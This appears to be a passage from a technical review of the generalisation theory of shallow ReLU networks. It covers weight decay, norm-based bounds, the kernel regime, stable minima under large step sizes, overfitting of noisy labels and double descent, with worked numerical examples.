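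The guarantees also assume that the target has a small norm, which becomes more restrictive as the number of inputs d grows. Wojtowytsch's results on bumps show that the norm of a function with a plateau grows exponentially with d. The variance term is almost proportional to M when d is large, so the number of examples required grows exponentially too. Norm-limited networks therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality only for targets whose norm stays moderate.

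The theorems also assume that training reaches a global minimiser, which can be NP-hard to find. A run that stops elsewhere may give a network with a larger norm or a worse fit. The rates also require a λ that suits the target's smoothness. That smoothness is unknown in practice, so people choose λ by validation error. Yang and Zhou leave open whether the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits noisy labels exactly, can reach the same rates. A later section covers this case.

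### Are the bounds too loose to explain anything?

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is above 1, since every network satisfies it. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) states that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and sometimes rise as test error falls. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also calls most of them vacuous, but notes that PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over a distribution of networks, do better for some networks. The calculation above has the same weakness, since it allows a gap of up to 1.7 for 10,000 examples.

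A more serious objection is that the bounds can get worse with more data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) found that some norms of trained deep ReLU networks, including the weights' distance from their starting values, increase with the number of training examples. If M grows at least as fast as √n, M/√n does not shrink. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that with small training batches, several published bounds rise as the dataset grows, while the test error falls. The 2019 paper also constructs networks that predict well, but for which any two-sided bound covering a whole class of functions at once is nearly vacuous.

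Yang and Zhou's proof gives a partial answer for weight decay. It shows that the norm of the global minimiser does not grow with n if the target has a small norm and λ has the right size. Growing norms are therefore a problem for networks trained without a suitable penalty, or on targets with a large norm. The constructed examples are consistent with the theorems, but they show that such bounds cannot explain every network that predicts well.

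Jiao and colleagues measured how the norm changes with width when nothing limits it. They trained networks with two hidden layers of smooth neurons to solve a differential equation with two inputs. As the width rose from 16 to 512, the number of parameters grew 785-fold, while the median product of the layers' norms grew only 3.8-fold. The median error fell from 1.3 to 0.1 percent. The norm is a better guide here than the parameter count, but a bound proportional to it would still have risen as the error fell.

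The best reply for shallow networks so far is to measure the norm from the random starting weights instead of from zero. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) finds that this version is much smaller than the ordinary norm and hardly changes with width. Unlike the earlier bounds in the comparison, the resulting bound stayed below 1 in every setting tested, though a bound below 1 can still be far above the true test error. The bound also suits networks that stay close to their starting weights, whereas the global minimum under weight decay does not depend on where training starts.

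## What does a wide network learn without weight decay?

With λ = 0, every network that fits the data exactly is a global minimum, so the starting weights and the step size determine which function a wide network learns. If the starting weights are large, the network learns a smooth curve instead of one with a few knots. Large steps prevent training from settling at some of the minima and can partly replace weight decay.

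### Why the neurons barely move

Suppose each of m neurons starts with random input weights of about size 1 and a random output weight of about 1/√m. To fit the data, the network's output has to change by an amount that does not depend on m. If all the neurons contribute, each output weight has to change by only about 1/m. The gradient for a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight, so the input weights change even less, by about m^(−3/2). With 10,000 neurons, the output weights start at about 0.01 and change by about 0.0001. The input weights start at about 1 and change by about 0.000001.

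This is the kernel regime. The input weights are practically fixed, so the network is a linear model whose features are the outputs of random neurons. For each training example, list the outputs of all the neurons. Every gradient step moves the output weights along a combination of these n lists. A change at right angles to all the lists would leave the training predictions as they are, and gradient descent never makes one. It therefore fits the data with the smallest possible sum of squared changes to the weights. (Even weak weight decay eventually takes a network out of this regime, as a later section explains.)

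### A smooth spline instead of a few knots

When a network has one input and its input weights and biases are fixed, its knots are fixed too. Suppose the slope has to change by 1 within a short interval that contains ten knots, all from neurons with input weights of 1 or −1. If the ten neurons share the change equally, the squares of their output weights sum to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one neuron makes the whole change, the sum is 1. Weight decay on both layers penalises total strength, which is 1 in both cases.

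Spreading the change over twice as many knots halves the sum of squares. Adding up over all intervals, the smallest sum of squares that produces a function f in a very wide network is proportional to

∫ f″(x)²/ζ(x) dx

where ζ(x) is the density of knots at x, with each neuron weighted by its squared input weight.

Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, proved a version of this for networks that train only their output weights, starting from zero. As the width grows, the learned function converges to a spline that minimises a similar integral. Their integral penalises right-facing and left-facing neurons separately, which mostly affects the function outside the range of the data. For example, if all the targets are 1, the function bends away from 1 beyond the outermost data points.

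Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, trained both layers. They proved that the network ends up within order m^(−1/2) of a spline, provided a suitable straight line is first subtracted from the targets. In their theorem, f in the integral is the difference between the learned function and the random function that the network computed at the start, so the learned function still depends on the random start.

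The starting distribution also determines how strongly bending is penalised at each x. If the input weights and biases are uniformly distributed, and the biases cover a wide enough range, ζ is constant over the data, so the solution is the natural cubic spline, the interpolant with the smallest integral of f″(x)². If the weights and biases are Gaussian with the same variance, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the same bend is penalised 100 times as much at x = 3 as at x = 0.

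The natural cubic spline through the four points of the earlier example, (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), has a second derivative that rises from 0 to 1.2 between the first two points, stays at 1.2 between the middle two and falls back to 0 at the last. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the spline dips to about −0.08, while every minimum-norm interpolant with free biases and a free linear term is zero there.

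| Function | Total slope change | Integral of f″(x)² |
|---|---|---|
| Single knot at 1.5 | 2 | infinite |
| Parabola between 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural cubic spline | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the kernel regime, adding neurons brings the network closer to the smooth spline, whereas under weight decay, one neuron plus the linear term already gives an optimal function.

Stopping early has much the same effect as a squared penalty. Jin and Montúfar found that the function after t steps is close to a smoothing spline, which minimises the squared error plus the integral above, with a weight proportional to 1/t on the integral. Heiss and colleagues tested this on 16 noisy samples of a sine wave, using 4,096 fixed neurons. They compared a network stopped early, the same network with a matching squared penalty on its output weights, and a classical smoothing spline. The three curves almost coincided over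 the range of the data. Early stopping can therefore keep a network from fitting noise, but with squared error the learned function depends linearly on the labels, so the minimax gap described in the previous section applies.

With several inputs, Jin and Montúfar found that if the starting directions and biases are uniformly distributed, training adds a function of the form

Σ_i c_i ‖x − x_i‖³ + a linear term

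to the starting function. Each term in the sum depends only on the distance from a training input, so no direction gets special treatment. That is a handicap when only a few of the inputs matter.

### A task where the kernel method needs far more data

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task with d inputs, of which only the first two carry information about the label. If the label is +1, the first input is 1 or −1 and the second is 0. If the label is −1, the first is 0 and the second is 1 or −1. The other d − 2 inputs are randomly 1 or −1. The function |x₁| − |x₂| classifies every example correctly, and four neurons can compute it.

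The kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, computed from the random starting network. Wei and colleagues proved that if n is below a certain multiple of d², this method misclassifies at least a fixed fraction of new examples, however the sum is weighted. A network of four or more neurons that minimises the logistic loss with sufficiently weak weight decay has an error rate of at most a multiple of √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. With 1,000 inputs, the kernel method needs 1,000 times as many examples, up to a constant factor.

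The guarantee for the network depends on its margin, which is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) on the training set after we scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1. The four-neuron network has eight nonzero weights, each 1 or −1, so the scaling divides its output by 8. Its margin is therefore 1/8, however many uninformative inputs there are.

Wei and colleagues proved that as λ goes to zero, the global minimum of the logistic loss with weight decay reaches the largest possible margin. If the squared weights sum to N and the margin is γ, the loss on the worst example is about e^(−Nγ). When N is large, a network with a larger margin therefore has a far smaller loss for the same penalty. The test error is at most of order C/(γ√n), where C is the length of the longest input. In this task C is √(d − 1), so the bound scales as √(d/n).

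Width affects this bound only through the best margin, which never falls as width grows because a wider network can copy a narrower one and set its other weights to zero. For a suitably small λ, even a network whose objective is twice the minimum has at least a twentieth of the best margin.

The kernel method fails because the uninformative inputs affect the similarity between examples much more than the first two inputs do. All the examples have the same length, so the similarity between two of them depends only on their inner product. The first two inputs contribute −1, 0 or 1 to it. With 1,000 inputs, the rest typically add or subtract about 32.

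The d² comes from comparing two sums of predictions. With the uninformative inputs fixed, there are two possible examples with label +1 and two with label −1. To classify all four correctly, the method's predictions must have a positive sum over the first pair and a negative sum over the second. But in each sum the effects of x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 nearly cancel, so both sums depend almost entirely on the uninformative inputs and are almost equal. If the absolute weights in the kernel sum total B, the two sums differ by at most order B/d, while their common part is often at least of order B/√n. The common part is then larger until n reaches a multiple of d². While it is larger, both sums have the same sign, so at least one of the four predictions is wrong.

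This result compares a global minimum with a kernel method, so Wei and colleagues also ran gradient descent with and without weight decay from the same large random weights. They used 200 training examples with 20 inputs each, labelled by a network of ten neurons. Without weight decay, few activation patterns changed during training, as expected in the kernel regime. With λ = 0.0005, the network moved further from its initial weights and reached a larger margin and higher test accuracy. The experiment did not test small initial weights, from which the neurons can move a long way even without weight decay.

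### How large steps limit the norm

Gradient descent can settle only at minima whose curvature is small enough for its step size. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature κ, a step of size η changes the distance z from the minimum to (1 − ηκ)z. The distance shrinks only if κ is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 25 the distance grows by half at every step. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) call a minimum stable if its largest curvature is at most 2/η. In practice the curvature often rises during training and then hovers around this limit, which is called the edge of stability.

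For squared error, low curvature limits the strengths of the neurons. Take the loss to be half the mean squared error, and suppose the network fits the data exactly and has a bias on its output. Its largest curvature is then at least the squared length of the average gradient of its output over the training examples. For each neuron, this average has one part for the output weight, which is proportional to ‖w‖, and one for the input weights and bias, which is proportional to |a|. By the same inequality that turned weight decay into a sum of strengths, the squares of the two parts sum to at least 2|a|‖w‖g, where

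g = p² q √(1 + ‖x̄‖²)

Here p is the fraction of training examples that activate the neuron, q is their average distance from its fold and x̄ is their average position. The output bias adds 1 to the curvature, so at any stable minimum that fits the data

Σ_j |a_j|‖w_j‖ g_j ≤ 1/η − ½

If the fit is not exact, the right side has an extra term that grows with the training error. The left side is a weighted variation norm, so a larger step size forces this norm to be smaller, even without an explicit penalty.

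The factor p² makes the bound weak for neurons that few training inputs activate. If 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a right-facing neuron has g ≈ 0.14 with its knot at 0, but only about 0.00017 with its knot at 0.9. The second neuron can therefore be about 800 times as strong and contribute the same amount to the bound.

With one input, this matters only near the ends of the data. According to Liang and colleagues, Qiao and others proved in 2024 that stable minima reach an error of order n^(−4/5) on any interval strictly inside the range of the data, which matches the rate for weight decay. Over the whole range, Liang and colleagues prove only that the error is at most of order n^(−4/11), and they show that no guarantee can be better than order n^(−1/2).

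### Why flatness fails for logistic loss

With squared error, an error in a prediction adds the same curvature however large the prediction is. The logistic loss flattens out as predictions become more confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* uses this to construct networks that fit noisy labels at very flat points. For n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, some network outputs γ or −γ with the correct sign at every training input, and its largest curvature is at most of order

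(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For n = 100 and γ = 30, this is about 3 × 10^(−8), up to a constant. Such a network is stable at almost any step size, even if the labels are random.

The paper does prove a near-optimal guarantee between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the network remains uncertain about the label, but it also has to assume that the network already predicts fairly well. Keeping the weights small also rules out the construction, since γ cannot then grow without limit. Stability alone cannot rule out the bad solutions, though these results don't prove that gradient descent reaches them.

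### Neurons that fire on very few examples

When the network has several inputs, the factor p² is a problem even with squared error. Suppose the training examples are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and a neuron's fold lies halfway between the centre and the edge. The neuron fires on 25 percent of the ball with one input, about 4 percent with ten and about 4 parts in 100 million with a hundred. So as d grows, neurons that fire on very few training examples become easy to find, and the curvature limit hardly restricts them.

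Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering, because the folds break the dataset into small pieces that different neurons fit with large weights. They proved that stable minima still generalise as n grows, with an error of at most about n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)). They also proved that for targets with a limited weighted norm, no guarantee can be better than n^(−2/(d+1)). The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error at each rate. For one input, it uses the sharper lower bound of n^(−1/2).

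| Inputs | Weight decay | Stable minima, best possible | Stable minima, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 45 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^60 |

The rates being compared apply to different sets of targets. The rate for weight decay holds for targets with a small ordinary norm, while many more targets have a small weighted norm, including some that no method could learn quickly. The table therefore shows how much less a curvature limit rules out than weight decay does, but it does not prove that large steps do worse on every target.

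In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, gradient descent with a large step size and no weight decay produced neurons with large weights that fired on very few inputs, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. Adding weight decay reduced the error to about 0.055.

### Data and connections that prevent shattering

Real data rarely fill a high-dimensional ball evenly. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) studied how the shape of the data changes the guarantee. If every hyperplane through a point leaves at least a tenth of the data on each side, any neuron that bends the function at that point fires on at least a tenth of the examples. Its weight g then cannot be tiny, so the curvature limit bounds the ordinary norm in the region made up of such points. Outside that region the limit constrains the norm only weakly, so the guarantee is stronger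 when fewer examples lie there.

For data on a union of k-dimensional balls, they proved that the gap between training and test error is at most of order n^(−1/(2k+4)), up to logarithms, regardless of the number of inputs. With k = 2, halving this bound takes 256 times as much data. The bound still shrinks far more slowly than the n^(−1/2) bound for networks with a limited norm, where halving takes four times as much data.

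The opposite extreme is data on the surface of a sphere, where a hyperplane can separate any training point from the rest. A neuron that is active only on that point can correct the network's error there while adding about 1/n² to the weighted norm. Using one such neuron for each of the n points adds about 1/n in total, so a network can fit any labels and remain stable. Weight decay instead penalises the total strength of these neurons, which is at least proportional to n.

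Applying each neuron to small patches of the input can improve generalisation even when the inputs lie on a sphere. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* studies networks of this kind, with patches of k inputs, as in a convolutional network. The weights g then depend on the distribution of the patches rather than that of the full inputs. Any small set of coordinates of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is usually close to zero, so most patches lie near the centre of their space, where a hyperplane cannot easily isolate them. For patches much smaller than the full input, the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/6), with a correction of order k/d to the exponent.

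The choice of patches matters as much as their size. In one example from the paper, each data point lies on a sphere in three dimensions, with two zeros added after each coordinate to make nine inputs. Patches of three neighbouring inputs contain one coordinate each, so they lie on a line. Patches that take every third input recover all three coordinates, so they lie on a sphere. The paper also proves that if a hyperplane can isolate individual patches, a stable network can fit any labels. Patches from CIFAR-10 photographs, taken as standard convolutional networks take them, were concentrated and hard to isolate.

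## How strong should weight decay be when the data are noisy?

When λ is vanishingly small, the best network approaches a minimum-norm interpolant, which fits the noise too. This can fail badly however wide the network is, at least with squared error and one input variable. A larger λ leaves part of each label unfitted, and if λ is well chosen, that part is mostly noise.

In 2022 Mallinar and others distinguished three outcomes when a method fits noisy labels exactly and the sample keeps growing. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best possible value, tempered if the error settles at a worse but still useful level, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, if the predictions become no better than guesses.

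### Fitting every noisy label with one input

*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the minimum-norm interpolant with penalised biases and a free linear term. The inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and each label is the value of a function of limited slope, plus independent noise.

Connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines would give tempered overfitting here. Each line stays within the range of its two labels, so the error is about as large as the noise. But the minimum-norm interpolant merges knots to reduce its norm, and it can overshoot the labels at a merged knot.

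Suppose the true function is zero, the inputs are 0, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and noise has made the labels −1, 1, 1 and −1. The line through the first two points has slope 20, and the line through the last two has slope −20. The minimum-norm interpolant extends both lines into the wide gap until they meet at x = 0.6, at a height of 11. Over that gap its mean absolute error is 6 and its mean squared error is about 44, while joining neighbouring points with straight lines would give 1 for both. If the close points are 0.01 apart instead of 0.1, the peak reaches 101, the mean absolute error is 51 and the mean squared error is about 3,400. The steep lines add little error between the close points because those intervals are short.

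In a large random sample, some gaps have two much shorter neighbours. The share of gaps whose neighbours are both shorter than a small fraction ε of the typical gap is proportional to ε², and with unlucky labels such a gap holds a spike of height about 1/ε. Halving ε therefore makes the spikes four times rarer and twice as high. Their contribution to the absolute error halves, so the total stays finite. Their contribution to the squared error stays the same, so the total keeps growing as larger samples turn up ever closer pairs. (By this reckoning it grows slowly, about as fast as log n.)

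Joshi and colleagues proved that, with probability approaching 1, the absolute error stays within a constant factor of the noise level, while for Gaussian noise the squared error exceeds any fixed bound. If the inputs are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height of the function, and overfitting is tempered under squared error too. The squared error therefore grows without bound only when the labels are noisy and the inputs are unevenly spaced.

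Averaged over all possible training sets, even the absolute error is infinite, because the network extends the line through the first two points to the edge of the range, and that line can be arbitrarily steep. If weight decay doesn't penalise the biases, connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines also gives a minimum-norm interpolant, so some minimum-norm solutions show tempered overfitting and others catastrophic overfitting.

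### Fitting flipped labels in classification

In classification only the sign of the output matters, so a tall spike does no more harm than a low one. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) analysed a task where the correct label is always +1, but noise flips each training label to −1 with probability p. The error is the share of new inputs that the network labels −1.

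They assume that the network classifies every training example correctly, flipped ones included. They also assume that its weights are a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights and biases while keeping every margin y_i f(x_i) at 1 or more. (Gradient flow on the logistic loss approaches the direction of such a point once it has classified all the training examples correctly.)

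With one uniformly distributed input, overfitting is tempered. Suppose each training label is flipped with probability p, and the network minimises its weight norm while fitting every label with a fixed margin. For large samples, the test error at any local minimum of this problem lies between two constant multiples of p. For other stationary points the proven bounds are looser, with a multiple of p⁵ as the lower bound and a multiple of √p as the upper.

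We can calculate the error rate exactly for minimum-norm solutions with free biases. Drabik and colleagues showed that these solutions equal 1 and −1 at the two training points on either side of a switch in label, so they cross zero halfway between. If each label is flipped with probability p, a share 2p(1 − p) of the gaps between neighbouring points have opposite labels at their ends, and the network is wrong on half of each. It is wrong on the whole of each gap with two flipped labels, which make up a share p². The total error is p(1 − p) + p² = p, the same as for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example.

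Overfitting can be benign when the input dimension d is high. Kornowski and colleagues show that the error falls exponentially as d grows, at any width that can fit the data. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that d is at least of order n², up to logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. The noise level p must be below some constant, and n must be at least of order 1/p. The sum of squared weights must also be within a factor of order 1/√p of its minimum.

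In so many dimensions, random inputs are almost at right angles to each other. The network needs smaller weights if it uses the biases to output +1 everywhere and separate directions only for the exceptions than if it fits every example with its own direction. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.05, it has to fit only about 50 exceptions separately, because the biases fit the other 950. A new input is nearly at right angles to all the exceptions, so they hardly affect its output. This argument relies on biases. A network with two neurons and no biases gets at least half of new inputs wrong if the training set contains even one flipped label.

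The condition on d is severe, since 1,000 examples would require an input dimension of about a million. Kornowski and colleagues' experiments suggest that a much smaller d is enough. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples and saw a gradual shift from tempered to benign overfitting as d rose relative to n. With 500 examples, networks of 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same curves. For p near one half, however, the error stayed well above zero even at the highest d they tried.

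It isn't clear how far this extends to tasks where the correct label varies, because then the biases alone cannot represent it. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) finds tempered overfitting for input dimensions in between, but in deep networks with binary weights.

### Leaving the noise unfitted

A small positive λ is enough to remove the spike in the regression example. With unpenalised biases and an unpenalised linear term, the penalty is λ times the total slope change, which is 10(z₂ − z₁) + 10(z₃ − z₄) for predictions z₁ to z₄. This penalty moves each prediction towards zero by 10λ.

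| λ | Predictions | Slope of the first line | Height of the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.05 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.09 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 or more | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1 the network recovers the true function. If the same four labels belonged to inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, each prediction would move by only λ, and the bend would remain until λ = 1. As λ increases, the network first stops fitting sharp differences between the labels of close points, because fitting them takes a lot of norm. Noise creates many such differences that a smooth target would not.

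The dual problem suggests how large λ should be in general. A neuron survives only if its correlation with the network's errors reaches λ, so noise alone cannot support a neuron if λ is above ξ, the largest correlation between the noise and any neuron of unit length. Let h be the true function, M its norm, η the list of noise values, and f the best network, with norm V. The objective of f is no higher than that of h, which gives

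½‖f − h‖² ≤ η·(f − h) + λM − λV ≤ 2λM

where f and h stand for their lists of values on the training inputs. The second step holds for λ ≥ ξ because η·(f − h) is then at most λ(V + M). The mean squared distance from the truth on the training inputs is therefore at most 4λM/n. Taking λ at least twice ξ also keeps V below 3M, so the earlier guarantees for networks of limited norm apply to new inputs.

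On average, ξ is at most 2σR√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and R is the greatest length of an input. This follows from the random-walk argument used for Rademacher complexity. If σ = R = M = 1 and n = 10,000, then 2σR√n is 200, and λ = 200 gives a bound of 0.08. The bound does not depend on width if the network can represent h. If it can't, we add to the bound the mean squared error of the best approximation to h with norm at most M, which never increases as the network widens. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (Yu, 2025) uses a bound of this kind for networks of any depth.

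The weight decay λ should grow roughly as √n, where n is the number of examples, when the loss is a sum over examples, and shrink roughly as 1/√n when it is an average. To get their faster rates, Yang and Zhou use a λ that grows a little more slowly than √n.

### Letting λ shrink as the data and the network grow

Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, asked how λ has to change for the best network to approach a minimum-norm solution as both n and m grow. They average the squared errors over the examples, so their penalty strength is λ/n in the notation used here. They leave the biases free, and they assume that the labels are exact values of a target of finite norm. Their theorem requires

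- λ/n to go to zero;
- λ/n to shrink more slowly than 1/m;
- λ/n to shrink more slowly than (log n)/√n.

Under these conditions, the best network approaches the target wherever there are data. In regions without data, it approaches a continuation of least norm. If several continuations have the least norm, which one it approaches may vary.

The first condition is needed because the penalty pulls the fit away from the target, which adds a term proportional to λ/n times the target's norm to the error bound. The other two conditions keep the penalty large compared with a finite network's approximation error and a finite sample's random variation. Without them, a network with a larger norm could reduce the loss through these errors by more than it increases the penalty.

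These conditions only describe the limit as n grows. At n = 10,000, (log n)/√n is 0.09, so λ/n can hardly be both much larger than this and close to zero. At n = 100 million, it is 0.002, which leaves a wider range. The theorem doesn't cover noisy labels, but its last condition does require λ to be above the √n level that keeps the network from fitting noise.

Park and colleagues trained networks of 200 neurons to fit |x| at 30 points, all between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. Every convex way of filling the gap between −1 and 1 has the same minimum norm, whether the function follows |x| down to 0 or stays flat at height 1. When the starting weights were large and λ was zero, the networks often learned functions that were not convex and so did not have the minimum norm. With λ/n at 0.002 or 0.005 they learned convex functions, but the final training loss rose from about 0 to 0.0002 and 0.001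 respectively. Stronger decay and larger starting weights also moved the solution closer to the flat line.

They also trained networks of 12,000 neurons on the bump problem that Wojtowytsch had solved (1 at the origin, 0 outside the unit ball). With 3 inputs, the learned function, averaged over all directions, had almost exactly the same shape as his solution. With 31 inputs, the shape was the same but 3.5 times as wide without weight decay and 3.8 times as wide with λ/n = 0.00001. Stretching the bump lowers its norm and, in 31 dimensions, barely affects the fit, because the exact solution is already nearly zero over most of the ball. The networks came close to the minimum-norm shape even without weight decay, and adding it changed the result only a little.

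### The peak near the width that just fits the data

When λ is zero or too small, test error can fall as width grows, rise to a peak near the width at which the network can just fit every training label, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it at least as far back as the physicist Opper, about three decades before the 2019 work that made it famous. More label noise makes the peak higher, according to earlier experiments reviewed in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025).

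The cause is clearest when the input weights are frozen, which makes the network a linear model with one feature per neuron. Fitting the labels then divides the noise in each direction of the data by a singular value of the feature matrix. When there are as many features as examples, the smallest singular values are close to zero, so even a little noise produces very large weights. Adding more features moves these values away from zero and makes the least-norm fit less sensitive to noise. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) illustrates this with 30 noisy points and random, fixed input weights. The fitted curve swings wildly with 30 neurons and becomes smoother with more.

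If both layers train, the features are no longer fixed, but extra width still helps in a similar way. When a network can only just fit the labels, few solutions are available, and they may all have a large norm. Adding neurons can lower the smallest norm needed to fit the labels, but only up to the critical width m*. Beyond m*, any further fall in test error must come from training or from which of the minimum-norm solutions is chosen.

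### Flattening the peak

In a linear model, a squared penalty of strength λ multiplies the noise in a direction with singular value γ by γ/(γ² + λ) instead of 1/γ. For γ = 0.01 and λ = 1, this reduces the squared error caused by unit noise from 10,000 to 0.0001. For γ = 10 and the same λ, the error hardly changes.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best λ removes the peak in test error for linear regression when the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. If λ is optimal for each model and sample size, expected test error never rises as either grows. For a model with D coefficients β and noise variance σ², the best value is λ = Dσ²/‖β‖², whatever the number of examples.

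In one of their examples, D is 500, σ is 0.5 and β has length 1, so the best λ is 125. The table gives expected squared test errors calculated from their formulas. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.25.

| Training examples | No penalty, least norm | λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 510 | 14.1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 examples to 510 makes the error 14 times as large. With the best λ, more data always help.

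The theorem does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues found a case with two inputs, one with much noisier labels than the other, where the error under the best λ rises from 8.157 with one training example to 8.179 with two. For some linear problems the best penalty is zero or negative, as *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) notes.

Their experiments went beyond linear regression but did not include shallow networks with both layers trained. With frozen random ReLU features and 500 images of clothing, the test error of weakly penalised models peaked as the number of features grew, and the best λ removed the peak. With five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories), test error fell almost steadily as width grew when λ was tuned for each width. No single λ was best at every width, so reusing a value tuned on a small network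 for a large one may miss some of the benefit.

Increasing λ with width in the wrong way can create a peak in the test error. Yu proved this for networks with a penalty on the products of weights along each path from input to output, which for a shallow network amounts to penalising the neurons' total strength. In his schedule, λ rises with width until the network can just fit the data, as his guarantee for smaller networks requires. The error then falls, rises and falls again as width grows, but the rise comes from too much shrinkage, not from fitting noise. He also proved that no constant λ can both satisfy the small-network guarantee near the peak and reach the low error of wide networks. This is consistent with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who choose λ for low test error at each size. With a constant λ just above the noise level, the bound derived earlier never rises with width.

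### What trained shallow networks do

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for shallow ReLU networks with both layers trained. Liu and Lu trained networks of 17 to 4,097 neurons to add modulo 113, using several strengths of weight decay and 200,000 passes over the training data. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and gave a fixed share of those random wrong answers.

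Liu and Lu found double descent with AdamW, Adam and Muon (a newer optimiser), and with 40, 50 and 60 percent of the pairs as training data. Once a network was wide enough to fit the wrong answers, adding neurons never reduced its test accuracy. Stronger weight decay moved the peak in test error to larger widths, because a network of a given size could no longer fit all the wrong answers. A given decay strength λ can therefore put a network at the peak when a weaker or stronger one would not. Liu and Lu keep the decay strength fixed along each curve, so their results do not show whether choosing the best strength at each width would remove the peak.

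They also found that networks can learn both the rule and the noise. When 80 percent of the training answers were wrong, the raw predictions were poor, but keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights brought test accuracy close to perfect. This filter works because the correct solution to modular addition is built from waves, so it would not work for most tasks.

Other shallow networks show no peak in test error. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), ReLU networks of 2 to 10,000 neurons learned MNIST without weight decay. Ten neurons or fewer were enough to fit the training sets, and the experiment shows only the second descent. Neyshabur and colleagues saw the same steady fall in 2014, with and without tuned weight decay. However, *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional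 Functions* (2026) reports that test error rises again in extremely wide shallow networks. It attributes the rise to hidden neurons that fail to learn useful features, which would fit the kernel regime.

In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mishkin and others varied λ using a convex solver, which avoids the question of whether training found the minimum. They allowed 10, 100 or 1,000 activation patterns, a rough stand-in for width, and drew ten sets of each size. On a small medical dataset, test accuracy rose and then fell as λ increased, and sparse networks did best. Accuracy varied little between draws, even with few patterns.

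An exact theory of the whole curve exists only for simpler models, such as linear regression, random features and kernel methods (*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, 2026). *The Nuclear Route* (2025) also gives formulas for the trained network's error under weight decay when the network is wide and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For the same kind of neuron, simulations in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) show that weak decay lets the network fit label noise, which raises its error, and suggest that an intermediate λ is best.

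*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent matters little in practice, because people normally use weight decay, early stopping or both, and because it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. For a shallow network on noisy data, the safest way to choose λ is still to try a range of values at the intended width and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. If the noise level is roughly known, the √n rule gives a starting point for that search.

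## Does gradient training find these solutions?

Gradient training stops at the best network that its neurons' activation patterns allow. If those patterns include every pattern that some optimal network uses, training has found a global minimum. A wide enough network with random starting weights almost always has them, but the required width can be billions of times larger than the n neurons that are enough to represent an optimum.

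### Where training can stop

Gradient descent with small steps can settle only at a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero in every direction. (If a ReLU's input is exactly zero for some example, the slope is undefined, and some average of the nearby slopes must be zero instead.) Wang and colleagues proved that every stationary point of the weight decay objective corresponds to a global minimum of a smaller convex programme. This is the exact programme from earlier, restricted to the activation patterns that the network's neurons have at that point. Ergen and Pilanci describe it as a sampled programme, in which training has chosen the sample. (AdamW does not minimise this objective, so the result does not cover it.)

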